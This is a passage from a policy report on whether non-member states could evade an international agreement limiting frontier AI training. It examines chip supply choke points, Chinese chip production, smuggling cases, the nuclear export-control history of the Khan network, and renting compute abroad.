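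But an AI developer may not need to move any hardware. George and colleagues point out that cloud companies can route AI work to data centres in other countries, which makes the emissions from that work easy to shift. This applies most clearly to small jobs, such as answering users' questions. A frontier training run can move this way only if a big enough cluster is already available in the other country. If one is, the developer has to send only code and data, which could take far less time than shipping mining machines to Texas.

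Existing capacity also mattered for mining. The United States was the second-largest mining country before the ban and gained the most from it, and the equipment went mostly to US states that already had mining farms. By the same logic, displaced AI training would most likely move to non-members that already have large data centres and spare power.

China also made no attempt to stop mining machines from leaving the country. It was by far the largest manufacturer of mining equipment, and one Beijing company, Bitmain, made 70 per cent of the world's Bitcoin machines in 2018. The government banned the use of these machines, but exports kept rising. An AI agreement could restrict chip exports as well as training, so a developer who wanted to move abroad might have to leave its hardware behind.

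## Whether a non-member could obtain the chips

A developer that leaves its hardware behind is set back only if it cannot replace it. A haven, meaning a non-member that hosts work the members restrict, needs AI chips with fast memory and networks, as well as a building, electricity and skilled operators. No agreement on frontier AI has yet tried to withhold these things from outsiders, so the closest evidence comes from US limits since 2022 on exports of advanced chips to China.

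### What a training site needs

| Need | Main suppliers | Time to obtain | Could members withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | American designers, a Taiwanese manufacturer | Months to buy, many years to make | Largely |
| Fast memory | Two South Korean firms and one American | Comes with the chip, years to make | Largely |
| Networking | Nvidia and other American firms, Huawei | Months | Only if China helps |
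| Electricity | The host country | Depends on spare capacity | Hardly |
| Building and cooling | Mostly local builders | About two years | Hardly |
| Operators | Engineers from AI and cloud companies | Months to recruit, longer to train | Hardly |

Many countries can build a data centre, but it takes time. Workers began clearing land for Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, in October 2023, and the first AI building was running by June 2025. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* finds that buildings there have taken about two years to go from the start of the shell to full operation. The site has cost an estimated $6.4 billion so far, for 170 megawatts of computing equipment. Epoch allows only about three months for fitting servers into a finished building. A non-member with an empty building and spare power could therefore be ready soon after its chips arrived, while one starting from bare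 land would give the members about two years' notice. A site of this size is also hard to hide, since Epoch could estimate Horinger's capacity from satellite images of its cooling equipment.

Electricity gives members little leverage over non-members. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China ahead of the G7 countries and their partners in energy but behind them in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. The Gulf states also have fuel and capital, but like China they depend on foreign technology for the best chips.

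Even the members' own companies cannot get all the chips they want. A May 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing, because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. The report draws lessons for American policy, but the shortage would also hinder a haven, which would have to outbid some of the world's richest companies. An agreement could accidentally end the shortage if members bought fewer chips and manufacturers were free to sell the rest elsewhere.

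### The choke points in chip-making

AI chips depend on four choke points, which are stages of the supply chain controlled by so few firms or states that those few can cut off everyone else.

The first stage is design. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). Google and Amazon supply much of the remainder, and Huawei has a small but growing share. The American government can therefore forbid most sales. But design is the easiest stage for China to replace. The Chinese companies Huawei, Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba all design AI chips, but they lack a factory that can make the best designs.

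Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. The more transistors a factory can fit on a given area, the more computing a chip can do. TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million on a square millimetre, while the best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading manufacturer, fits 113 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead through 2030.

SMIC is behind mainly because of lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns on silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which print the finest patterns. Export controls keep these machines out of China, and Epoch expects no Chinese equivalent until after 2030. SMIC instead uses an older kind of machine and exposes each layer several times, which is slower and costlier. Withholding lithography machines limits how good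 a country's next factory can be, but it works slowly because it doesn't stop the country from using the machines it already has.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. Without it, a processor spends much of its time waiting for data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. Memory is currently the tightest limit on Chinese chip production. Epoch estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese manufacturers can supply to Huawei.

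An agreement between only the United States and China would leave TSMC, ASML and the South Korean memory makers in non-member states. The United States could still influence these firms, because its export rules cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a November 2026 rule further tightened Chinese chip designers' access to foreign factories. But this influence depends on allies' cooperation, or at least their compliance. In carbon pricing, the most valuable state to recruit was the one where the work was most likely to move. For AI chips, it is at least as important to recruit the supplier states: Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, and Japan, which makes much of the other equipment used in chip factories.

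### Where the compute is now

The customs-based estimate given earlier, which includes the chips that China makes itself, puts 72 per cent of AI compute in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, leaving about 18 per cent for all other countries. The American share has hardly changed from older estimates. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

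China's share may not have fallen, even though newer estimates put it below the 15 per cent or so in older ones. The older figures count large clusters, and the newer ones count chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds, because little information is public. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's current share at about 11 per cent, measured by the power the chips draw, and assumes it will rise to around 15 per cent by 2031.

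The remaining 18 per cent could grow quickly. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts of very large projects planned outside the United States, China and Europe, well over a hundred times Horinger's present load. It also lists sites of several hundred megawatts planned in Malaysia, Japan and Australia. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) reports that state-backed companies are leading large projects in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Developers may never finish some of these projects. Europe 2031 acknowledges that the largest are riskier than those in the United States or Europe, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that the war in Iran could disrupt Gulf investment. Nearly all of the projects also still need chips.

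Chips in a non-member state may belong to companies based in a member state. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and some of that compute is outside the United States. If the United States joined an agreement, it could give those companies orders about their compute abroad, even where it could not send inspectors.

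### How long an outside stock stays useful

Members can stop new chips from reaching a haven much more easily than recover chips already there. How much this matters depends on how quickly the existing chips lose their value.

A fixed stock of chips quickly loses value relative to a growing industry. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that the world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70 per cent of all AI compute is less than a year old. If a haven holds 10 per cent of the world's stock and then gets no more chips, its share falls to 3 per cent after a year and just under 1 per cent after two. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Josh You) finds that sales have grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year. If the stock settles at that rate too, the haven's share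 falls to 4 per cent after a year and 1.6 per cent after two.

Old chips also cost more to run for the same work. Researchers often measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the work a single Nvidia H100 chip from 2022 can do. Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 chips each count as about 2.5. Nvidia says its newest generation, Rubin, does 5.4 times as much work as the previous generation for the same electricity.

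An agreement would change this calculation, because the haven's share shrinks only if everyone else keeps buying chips. If members stop covered runs, the haven only has to exceed their cap, rather than keep up with a moving frontier. Its old chips can do as many operations next year as they do today, and better algorithms would make them more useful over time. Cutting off new chips therefore prevents a haven's stock from growing, but a stock already large enough for a covered run remains large enough until the chips fail.

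### China's own chips

China is the only likely non-member with a chip industry of its own, so its position largely determines whether a supply cut-off could work. Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. The table gives Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates, in H100-equivalents except for the first row.

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei as a share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 25% |
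| Compute, 2026 | 0.88 million | 23 million | under 4% |
| Compute, 2028, with only Chinese HBM | about 1 million | nearly 100 million | about 1% |
| Compute, 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM added | about 11 million | nearly 100 million | about 11% |
| Compute, 2030, optimistic case | 12–18 million | 2028 level | 12–18% |

China could not make all 1.5 million of Huawei's 2026 chips alone. Only about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 use a slower type of memory that Chinese firms can supply, and most of the rest depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year.

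The loss of foreign suppliers already shows in Huawei's products. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main 2025 chip, found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. The 910C does about 76% of the work of an H100, but its successor, the Ascend 950, does only about half. Epoch thinks Huawei made the 950's processors smaller because SMIC, which has to make more of them, would produce too many defective large ones.

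Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's Horinger site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones in operation, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90 per cent confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, though perhaps not the largest. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 123,000 H100-equivalents at another site in Inner Mongolia and projects 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027.

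Seven per cent could be enough to exceed a fixed limit, even though it would be a poor position in a race. If all of Horinger's chips could work on one training run at a third of their rated speed, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in about six weeks.

It is uncertain whether a developer could train a frontier model on Huawei's Ascend chips. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, but its networks are more competitive. A Huawei system due in late 2026 connects 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks, though its chips cannot all communicate at full speed at the same time.

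DeepSeek has since turned to Ascend chips for inference, which means running finished models for users. It plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026), which would equal roughly 80,000 H100s. DeepSeek has no current plans to train on them, but they could help with training indirectly by freeing Nvidia chips from inference.

Other Chinese developers may have got further than DeepSeek. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this claim is technically plausible. DeepSeek's failure therefore shows that training on these chips was difficult at the time, but members would be rash to rely on it staying difficult.

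### The choke points with China inside and outside

If China joined, and the supplier states either joined or applied the same export rules, no remaining state could make advanced AI chips in quantity this decade. A non-member would have only its existing stock and whatever it could smuggle. Members would also control the networking equipment that China might otherwise sell to it. To build its own supply chain, a non-member would have to replace TSMC, ASML and the memory makers at once, which China has not managed with a chip industry far larger than any remaining state's.

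If China stayed outside the agreement, non-members would always have some supply of new chips. Epoch puts Chinese production in 2028 at one million H100-equivalents with only Chinese memory, enough to fill about twelve sites the size of today's Horinger. The usual comparison with Nvidia's much larger output is misleading here, because members would have agreed not to use that output for covered runs.

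China could also supply chips to other non-members, but for now it has few to spare. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because demand at home exceeds supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). If China were outside the agreement, it would therefore be a more immediate problem as a place to train models than as a supplier of chips to others. That could change as China's memory production grows.

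### Chips that get through despite controls

Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in China and about eight times the capacity of Horinger. The range is wide because the evidence consists largely of allegations and traders' accounts. Epoch AI made one estimate from reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and another from reports of resale inside China, and the two overlapped substantially.

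Trade statistics also suggest that chips are being smuggled into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though customs figures can differ for other reasons.

The largest public case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American authorities have investigated since 2024 over whether it diverted chips to China. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and complies with export controls. According to a Bloomberg report in Free Malaysia Today (2026), Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of its founding in 2023, and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg also reported that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre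 linked to Megaspeed's founder. The United States does not allow Nvidia to sell those chips to China.

The United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, about two years after the investigation began. The listing came about two weeks after a scandal over links between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive made the case front-page news. Rhodium Group mentions reports that the Commerce Department had paused its inquiry after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted it. Before that listing, the department had blacklisted no one since October 2025. The Trump administration held back more than a hundred other listings, including DeepSeek's, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

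These delays suggest that the weakest point may be a government's willingness to enforce its own rules. Members of an agreement would also be tempted not to enforce theirs, since their companies would lose sales and their diplomats would want other things from the haven. If China were a member, the agreement would have one advantage over the present controls, because it would include the main destination for smuggled chips.

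Smuggling seems better suited to increasing a country's total stock of chips than to building one large training site. A haven would need tens of thousands of compatible chips in one place, with the right network, and would have to obtain them before anyone traced the shipments. This would be easier for a state that openly protected the buyers, because it could ignore foreign investigators and assemble the chips at a national site. The estimates for China are therefore not an upper limit on what a haven could obtain.

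A Chinese developer's use of restricted chips does not prove smuggling. Researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in six Chinese AI models, but Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) notes that the developers may have used data centres abroad. Renting such chips was often legal until the American rule of November 2026.

### Whether denial speeds up a rival's supply

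Critics of export controls argue that the controls create the competitor they are meant to prevent. A country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to make them, and its manufacturers gain a home market without foreign rivals. Asia Society describes this concern about broad American restrictions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that tighter controls would make China self-reliant sooner. Harithas (2025) warned that other countries facing American limits on chip imports might form a bloc and follow a "Third Way" of their own.

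The argument is probably strongest for software. Nvidia's software improved because leading AI developers used it heavily and exposed its faults. Epoch notes that export controls push Chinese developers onto Huawei's chips, which could give Huawei the same kind of help. Huawei would not need lithography machines to improve its software this way.

The usual reply is that China would pursue self-reliance anyway. Rhodium Group expects Beijing to continue even if American policy wavers between selling and refusing. If so, refusing sales adds only a little to an effort already under way, while allowing them would add a lot of compute at once. In January 2026, the United States began deciding on licences for Nvidia's H200 chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s in one year would give China more AI computing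 power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Rhodium Group's scenarios compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. Strict enforcement against smuggling and rental, with no H200 licences, would raise the American lead in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 the lead would be 17 times if Chinese chip production grew slowly, but only 5 times if it grew strongly. In these scenarios, China's own chip production comes to matter more over three or four years than anything the United States withholds.

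The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different periods. The reply is convincing for an agreement meant to last a few years, because nobody can build a rival to TSMC and the memory makers that quickly. But the critics are probably right that an excluded China would eventually make its own chips during a halt of several decades, such as Scher and colleagues propose. Chip controls could then only give members more time to persuade China to join.

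A non-member could stockpile chips before even a short agreement took effect. Before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Negotiations over an AI agreement would probably be public and slow, and a state that did not intend to join could buy chips in the meantime. To prevent this, members would need to restrict chip exports before they had agreed on the rest of the terms.

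## How nuclear technology spread through suppliers outside the controls

Governments have restricted nuclear exports for more than fifty years, and for much of that time several capable suppliers stayed outside the rules. Some of them helped other states work towards nuclear weapons. The best-known case is the network that the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan ran from Pakistan. The network bought many of its goods from companies in states that had accepted the rules.

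### The treaty and the suppliers' groups

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. Parties without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. A party may sell nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons only if the material comes under safeguards, the accounting rules and inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). This rule applies even to buyers that never signed the treaty. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) calls the rule important because such buyers may have accepted no other non-proliferation obligation.

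The treaty did not say which equipment it covered, so fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to decide. According to the Zangger Committee's *History*, they agreed that a buyer state without nuclear weapons must not divert the material to explosives, must accept IAEA safeguards, and may resell the goods to another such state only if that state also accepts safeguards. Their list of goods became known as the trigger list, because exporting anything on it triggers safeguards. The understandings are not legally binding, and each member applies them through its own export law.

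In May 1974 India, which had not signed the NPT, tested a nuclear device using plutonium it had made in a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful use. Seven exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which first met in November 1975. France took part from the start, although it did not join the NPT until 1992. The NSG's guidelines are voluntary. In any group of suppliers, a buyer refused by one can turn to another, so one guideline says that when a participant refuses a sale, the others must not sell the same item to the same buyer.

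Other capable suppliers joined much later. The NSG dates in the table come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Who participates in the NSG?*.

| Supplier | Joined the NPT | Joined the NSG |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1992 | 1974 |
| South Africa | 1991 | 1995 |
| Argentina | 1995 | 1994 |
| Brazil | 1998 | 1996 |
| China | 1992 | 2004 |
| Pakistan | Never | Never |

The Zangger Committee was meant for NPT parties, so these states stayed outside it at first. It now has 39 members, including France and China. Unbound Medicine's *Zangger Committee (ZC)* reproduces an older list of 38, which also includes South Africa and Argentina but not Brazil.

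The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) was slow to tighten its rules. In 1978 the United States stopped nuclear exports to countries that had any facility outside safeguards. The NSG adopted the same condition only in 1992 (Miller 2017, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*). Until then, a buyer that rejected the American terms could look for easier ones from other members of the group.

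Suppliers that joined the NSG did not always end their earlier trade. The group's 1992 condition rules out new reactor sales to Pakistan, which keeps its weapons facilities closed to inspectors. When China joined in 2004, it had already agreed to build two reactors at Chashma, and the rules let it honour existing contracts. China then built two more at Chashma, arguing that an earlier agreement covered them, and two larger ones near Karachi. Work on another at Chashma began at the end of 2024. The United States disputed China's argument, but the NSG decides by consensus, so China could block any ruling against itself. The group had also weakened its own position in 2008, when it exempted India from the same condition at the request of the United States.

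The IAEA inspects the Chinese reactors in Pakistan, so they are not an obvious source of bomb material. But if a state joined an AI agreement late, with chip contracts already signed, a similar exemption for those contracts could let it keep supplying chips to a haven outside the agreement for years.

### The Khan network

In the 1970s Khan gathered secret information in Europe about gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium for reactor fuel or bombs. Pakistan's industry could not make them without help, so he recruited foreign businessmen and experts to obtain what it lacked. Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, describe how he and his associates gradually turned this import operation into an export business.

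Iran became the first major customer in 1987. In October 1990 an intermediary offered Khan's help to Iraq, but the Iraqis suspected a trap, and the Gulf War began before any deal was made. Libya began buying in 1997 and placed the largest order, for 10,000 centrifuges and a workshop to make more. It also received documents describing a nuclear weapon. North Korea was the third confirmed customer, though much less is known about what it bought.

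The customers, Iran, Libya and North Korea, had all signed the NPT and were cheating on it with help from Pakistan, which had never signed. An inspector looking for secret work in Libya would have had to trace purchases through several other countries.

Khan's deputy, B. S. A. Tahir, handled the money and shipping through a computer company in Dubai. He also had a factory in Malaysia make centrifuge parts from Pakistani designs, according to US President Bush (2004), whose speech *Remarks at the National Defense University* made many of the details public. Other agents bought parts in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, using front companies to deceive the sellers. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates belonged to neither suppliers' group. Fitzpatrick (2007) told the US Congress in *Nuclear Black Markets* that the network chose countries with weak export laws for its workshops and shipping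 hubs, and it broke no law in some of them.

Much of the supply nevertheless came from countries inside the controls. Most of the equipment for Libya's workshop came from Europe, particularly from or through Spain and Italy, and Albright and Hinderstein note that not all of it was on the control lists. Italy had been in the NSG since 1978 and Spain since 1988, so the guidelines applied to their exporters. But a dealer could buy unlisted goods, or give a false destination for listed ones, and send them through Dubai.

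American and British intelligence agencies had watched Khan since the late 1970s, and by the late 1990s they had signs that he was helping Iran and North Korea. American pressure on Pakistan achieved little. Pakistan denied the accusations and feared that acting against Khan would disrupt its own weapons programme. The United States also had other interests in the country.

In October 2003 the two governments finally intervened. They had followed a shipment from the Malaysian factory to Dubai and on to the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. German and Italian authorities diverted the ship to Italy and found several 40-foot containers full of centrifuge components, which the manifest listed as used machine parts. Libya was already discussing an end to its weapons programmes with Britain and the United States, and it renounced them that December. The Arms Control Association's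 *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets* reports that Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004 and that President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him shortly afterwards.

Sixteen years passed between the first sale to Iran and the seizure. This delay had political as well as practical causes, as did the two years the United States took to blacklist Megaspeed.

Few of Khan's associates faced serious punishment. By 2007 investigators had publicly identified about 40 people, but only a handful were in prison. FFI (2007), a Norwegian defence research institute, counted about fifteen people charged in eight countries, with sentences ranging from fines to seven years in prison. Investigators traced the network to about 30 countries, each with its own export laws, and American RadioWorks notes that no international body could prosecute the smugglers.

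### Whether outside help leads to weapons

The Khan network is one case, and researchers disagree about how much foreign help matters in general. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) examined "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with weapon design, supplies of bomb material, or help building the plants that make it. The study found twelve recipients between 1945 and 2000. The table adds whether each supplier was in the NSG when the help began.

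| Recipient | Help began | Supplier | Supplier in the NSG? | First weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1958 | Soviet Union | NSG did not exist | 1964 |
| Israel | 1959 | France | NSG did not exist | About 1967 |
| Japan | 1971 | France | NSG did not exist | None |
| Pakistan | 1974 | France, later China | France yes, China no | About 1990 |
| Taiwan | 1975 | France | Yes | None |
| Iraq | 1976 | Italy | No | None |
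| Brazil | 1979 | West Germany | Yes | None |
| Egypt | 1980 | France | Yes | None |
| Iran | 1984 | China, Pakistan | No | None |
| Algeria | 1986 | China | No | None |
| Libya | 1997 | Pakistan | No | None |
| North Korea | 1997 | Pakistan | No | 2006 |

Every case that began after 1980 involved China or Pakistan, both outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group at the time. Up to 1980, most of the suppliers were Western governments, and in four cases the supplier had joined the group by the year its help began. The controls seem to have eventually worked on participants, and the remaining trade passed to outsiders.

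In Pakistan, one supplier may have replaced another. American pressure helped to end a French contract in the 1970s, and China gave Pakistan enrichment technology, bomb material and a weapon design between 1981 and 1986. But Kroenig found in earlier work that governments are more likely to give such help to states that share an enemy with them. China and Pakistan were both rivals of India, so China might have helped even if France had delivered everything. That makes it impossible to say how much of the Chinese supply was leakage.

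Kroenig estimated that sensitive assistance raised a state's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by more than 700 per cent, after adjusting for wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances. Among the 18 states that had a weapons programme, the increase was 338 per cent. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is very uncertain because only nine states acquired weapons in the period, and only three of them had received such help. States that badly want a bomb also look harder for a supplier, and adjusting for wealth and rivalry only partly accounts for this.

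*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) argued that even ordinary civilian cooperation is dangerous. Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that recipients were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they faced security threats. This was true even of help such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

Miller disagreed, at least about nuclear power. Twenty-eight countries had power reactors running or under construction at some point before 2010 and never pursued weapons. In nine statistical models, Miller found no significant link between such reactors and the start of a weapons programme, though programmes start so rarely that a modest effect would be hard to detect. Miller counted 17 weapons programmes from 1954 onwards. Four of the nine in countries with nuclear energy programmes succeeded, as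 did three of the eight in countries without.

The two results partly concern different kinds of foreign help. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor, so an agreement is a poor sign of an energy programme. Kroenig's measure leaves out reactors and scientific exchanges. The evidence that foreign help increases the risk is therefore strongest for bomb-making technology and weakest for power stations.

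Miller also explains why civilian trade might discourage weapons. Foreign contracts and inspections give intelligence agencies more to watch, and a country that depends on imported fuel has more to lose from sanctions. Similarly, a non-member that bought AI chips from members under inspection might give them information and some leverage, which they would lose under a complete embargo. The leverage would be weaker than with reactors, however, because a reactor regularly needs new fuel, while a chip keeps working after delivery.

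Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, doubts that controlling technology can work for much longer. In a 2014 interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he described a study of 21 centrifuge programmes. The study found that the technical barrier had disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, as once-advanced manufacturing became ordinary. More than a dozen countries had developed centrifuges independently. An inability to run a research programme still held back Libya, and possibly Iraq. If Kemp is right, an outside supplier mostly saves a capable state time, and makes the greatest difference to a badly organised one. Even then, the help may not be enough. After six years as a customer, Libya still lacked the parts for one complete centrifuge of the type it had ordered in bulk.

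### A rule for every state

The Khan affair persuaded governments that voluntary groups of exporters were not enough. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to outlaw trafficking in weapons of mass destruction by private persons and to control exports and goods in transit. It also binds Pakistan, India and Israel, which are not parties to the NPT. Fitzpatrick describes it as the first rule to make states responsible for what leaves their borders.

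Three years later, follow-through had been "feeble, to the point of negligence", in Fitzpatrick's judgment. Many countries still had no laws on nuclear-related trade, more had not put theirs into practice, and only a handful investigated violations thoroughly and imposed strict penalties. Even Japan and the European Union lacked controls on goods in transit. The resolution had no common list of goods, because its drafters thought agreeing on one was politically impossible, and it provided no means of verification. A Council committee collects states' reports and arranges assistance, but it has no power to inspect ports or punish governments. In 2022 the Council extended the committee's mandate to 2032.

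Governments also resisted tighter rules within the existing groups. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that one multilateral body had not adopted two 2004 US proposals for new restrictions on sensitive nuclear exports.

A similar resolution on AI chips could impose duties on a haven that refused to join an agreement. It would be most useful against brokers and shipping hubs in small states. But each of the Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, so it would fail if China or the United States stayed outside the agreement and opposed it. The members would also need to give customs officers in dozens of countries the training and equipment to enforce it.

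### What the record suggests for AI

By 2000, nine states had acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea became the tenth in 2006. This was far fewer than many governments had once feared. Export controls are part of the reason, but so are alliances, sanctions and most capable states' decisions not to build a bomb. Even among the twelve states that received sensitive nuclear help, only four acquired nuclear weapons.

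Delay is easier to see, though no one can say exactly how much of it the controls caused. Pakistan started its programme in 1972 and, by Kroenig's dating, assembled its first weapon in about 1990. By 2007, Iran had been Khan's customer for two decades and had no bomb. Israel went from a small research programme to a weapon in less than ten years after France built it a reactor and a plant to extract plutonium. The form of the help may partly explain the difference. A friendly government can supply whole facilities and send engineers to get them running, whereas the Khan network mostly sold components and designs and left its customers to make them work. North Korea made its first bomb from plutonium, not with the uranium technology that Khan had sold it.

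Kemp found that many countries could make centrifuges with ordinary industrial tools. AI chips are easier to control in this respect, because advanced chips depend on a few choke points that no new producer can quickly replace. A centrifuge plant is also much easier to hide than a data centre large enough for a frontier training run.

Once chips are on the market, though, they are harder to track than nuclear equipment, because manufacturers sell millions a year to ordinary companies. Smuggled chips also arrive finished, so half a shipment still provides roughly half the computing power. Libya, by contrast, ordered about a million centrifuge parts and could not use a delivery with essential parts missing.

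Software is even harder to intercept than hardware. The authorities could stop the *BBC China* because its cargo filled containers, but a model's weights can cross a border over a network, and their owner may never know that someone has copied them. Khan had already put centrifuge designs on computer disks, which Fitzpatrick says lowered the technical barriers considerably, but his customers still had to build the machines and learn to run them. Someone who steals a finished model's weights can skip the training and needs far fewer chips to run the model than it took to train it.

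## Renting computing power in another country

Model weights also cross borders legally. A developer can rent chips in another country, train a model on them remotely and download the weights, without importing chips or building a data centre. The best evidence on the scale of this practice comes from Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips they cannot buy under American export controls.

### How a developer trains on someone else's chips

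The developer, or one of its subsidiaries, usually rents a set number of chips from a cloud company for a fixed period. The cloud company owns the chips and either runs the data centre itself or leases space from a firm that does. Staff at the site maintain the power and cooling and replace failed machines. The developer's engineers may never visit, since they can log in remotely to upload their code and training data and start the run. Their software regularly saves a copy of the model's weights at the site, and when the run ends, the engineers transfer the last copy home.

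The transfers take little time compared with the training. Twenty trillion tokens (short pieces of text) at four bytes each fill 80 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry in about 18 hours. Transferring the finished weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes less than half an hour.

Controls on shipping goods don't cover rented computing power because the chips stay where they are. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the American export control statute covers the "export, re-export, and in-country transfer" of goods, software and technology. A Malaysian cloud company could lawfully import Nvidia chips, keep them in Malaysia and sell computing time to a customer in China. The customer could then send in its data and get back model weights without any chip going to China.

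### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

TechSpot reports that Chinese developers have steadily shifted to foreign clusters since April 2025, when the United States tightened controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. They leased capacity from non-Chinese operators, which gave them better chips and complied with the rules. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, are among the companies that trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. ByteDance gained access to Nvidia's B200 chips through a Malaysian cloud company, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s.

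Training abroad and serving users at home suits these companies because Huawei's chips have proved more useful for running models than for training them, as DeepSeek found. A developer can train a model on rented Nvidia chips and then run it on Chinese ones.

Much of Malaysia's capacity is in Johor, across the strait from Singapore, where operators built heavily after Singapore paused approvals for new data centres in 2019. The Carnegie Endowment reports that American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure across Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. It expects much of the region's computing power to serve Chinese customers, who have reserved it in contracts of five to seven years. If an agreement took effect partway through such contracts, the host state might want the kind of exemption that China got for its reactor deals in Pakistan.

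In July 2026 Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came close to the newest American models on benchmarks. A senior White House official then accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and of using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the official had not coordinated the accusation with the Commerce Department, whose enforcement staff began a review a few days later. Smuggling the chips would have been a crime, but renting them in Thailand was generally legal at the time if the operator had acquired them lawfully. Outsiders can verify little of the accusation without knowing who the Thai party is.

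### How much computing power they rent

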